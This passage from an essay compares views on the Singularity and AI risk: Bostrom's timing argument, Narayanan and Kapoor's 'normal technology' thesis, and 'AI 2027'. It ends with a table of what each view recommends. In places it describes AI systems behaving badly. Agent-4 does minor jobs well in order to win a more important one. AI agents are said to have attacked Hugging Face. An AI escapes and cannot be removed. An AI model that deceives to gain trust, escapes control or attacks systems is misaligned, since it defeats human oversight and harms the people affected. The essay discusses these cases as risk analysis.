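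A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, apparently from Bostrom, says that he wouldn't endorse this way of valuing lives all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. That approach is reasonable, but it limits what the paper can support. Someone who gives future generations any weight still has to combine the two calculations, and the numbers in the 2003 paper are so large that safety will usually take priority unless the rule for combining them limits how much the number of lives can count. There is also a separate objection about consent. Showing that a risky surgery would raise life expectancy isn't enough to justify choosing it for eight billion other people, even though a patient may choose it for herself.

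### No Singularity at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the forecast itself in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its effects will probably take decades to spread. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from getting people to adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Electric motors did little for factories at first, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work before they gained much. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm, as in medicine. Thorstad expects AI research to run into diminishing returns. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on that,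 because hospitals and courts could be slow to change however quickly research advanced.

They also distinguish capability from power. A system can be very good at planning without controlling anything, and people decide how much control to give it. In their view, an AI would have to prove itself in many lower-stakes jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one, and an AI that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would fail long before then.

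This works well against a clumsy AI that takes every instruction literally, but less well against Agent-4, which does its less important jobs superbly in order to get a more important one. Slow adoption also gives little protection if the dangerous work happens inside an AI company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 didn't need hospitals or banks to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that attacking one company is very far from controlling the world, and that the sensible response is better computer security, which they already recommend.

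The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. In a joint article for *Asterisk* in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger kind of general AI, and that this stronger kind would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon.

Critics who make the distraction argument go further, claiming that talk of the Singularity or extinction does harm by drawing attention away from biased algorithms, surveillance and lost jobs. This argument is part of the TESCREAL critique, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a version of it. The worry is reasonable, because attention is limited and AI companies may prefer a debate about future machines to one about the products they sell now.

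Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence that such headlines don't distract the public from present harms, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who can pass a limited number of laws, and foundations, which have limited money.

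Even if the distraction were real, it wouldn't show that the danger was imaginary. A fire alarm may interrupt people who are repairing a leaking roof, but they still need to find out whether there is a fire.

### What each order recommends

Each position suggests different work now, and each could run into evidence against it.

| Position | What to do now | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
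| The explosion comes first | Protect AI models from theft, inspect how companies use AI internally, and prepare to stop during an explosion | An AI clearly worse than people at AI research escapes, and people can't get rid of it |
| There is no single turning point | Keep important decisions reversible, and test regularly whether people can still reverse them | One new model takes AI from helping researchers to replacing them within weeks |
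| The Singularity is the remedy | Build AI quickly, with a short pause before wide use on Bostrom's version | AI does most medical research for years, and old people die at almost the same rate |
| No Singularity is coming | Reduce present harms, and make society better at withstanding accidents and attacks | Hospitals, banks and armies hand important decisions to new models within months |

Some of this work fits more than one position. Better computer security would make it harder to steal a model like Agent-2 and also limit the damage from AI that never becomes superintelligent. People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who want superintelligence soon could both support a pause once general AI exists, though they would disagree about how long it should last.

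Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more sharply with "AI 2027" about who should have access to powerful AI. They oppose policies that would confine it to a few companies, because such policies would concentrate power and leave everyone else with less practice at defending themselves. "AI 2027" describes a scenario in which the theft of a single model intensifies an arms race, which suggests guarding models closely. It is hard for a government to keep access broad and also guard models closely, and choosing wrongly could make things worse.

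The observations also differ in how useful they would be as warnings. People could measure how fast hospitals and armies adopt AI while there was still time to change course. An escaped AI that nobody could remove would also be a warning, but a very dangerous one. The test of whether superintelligence cures old age would come last, because people would first have to build it and survive.
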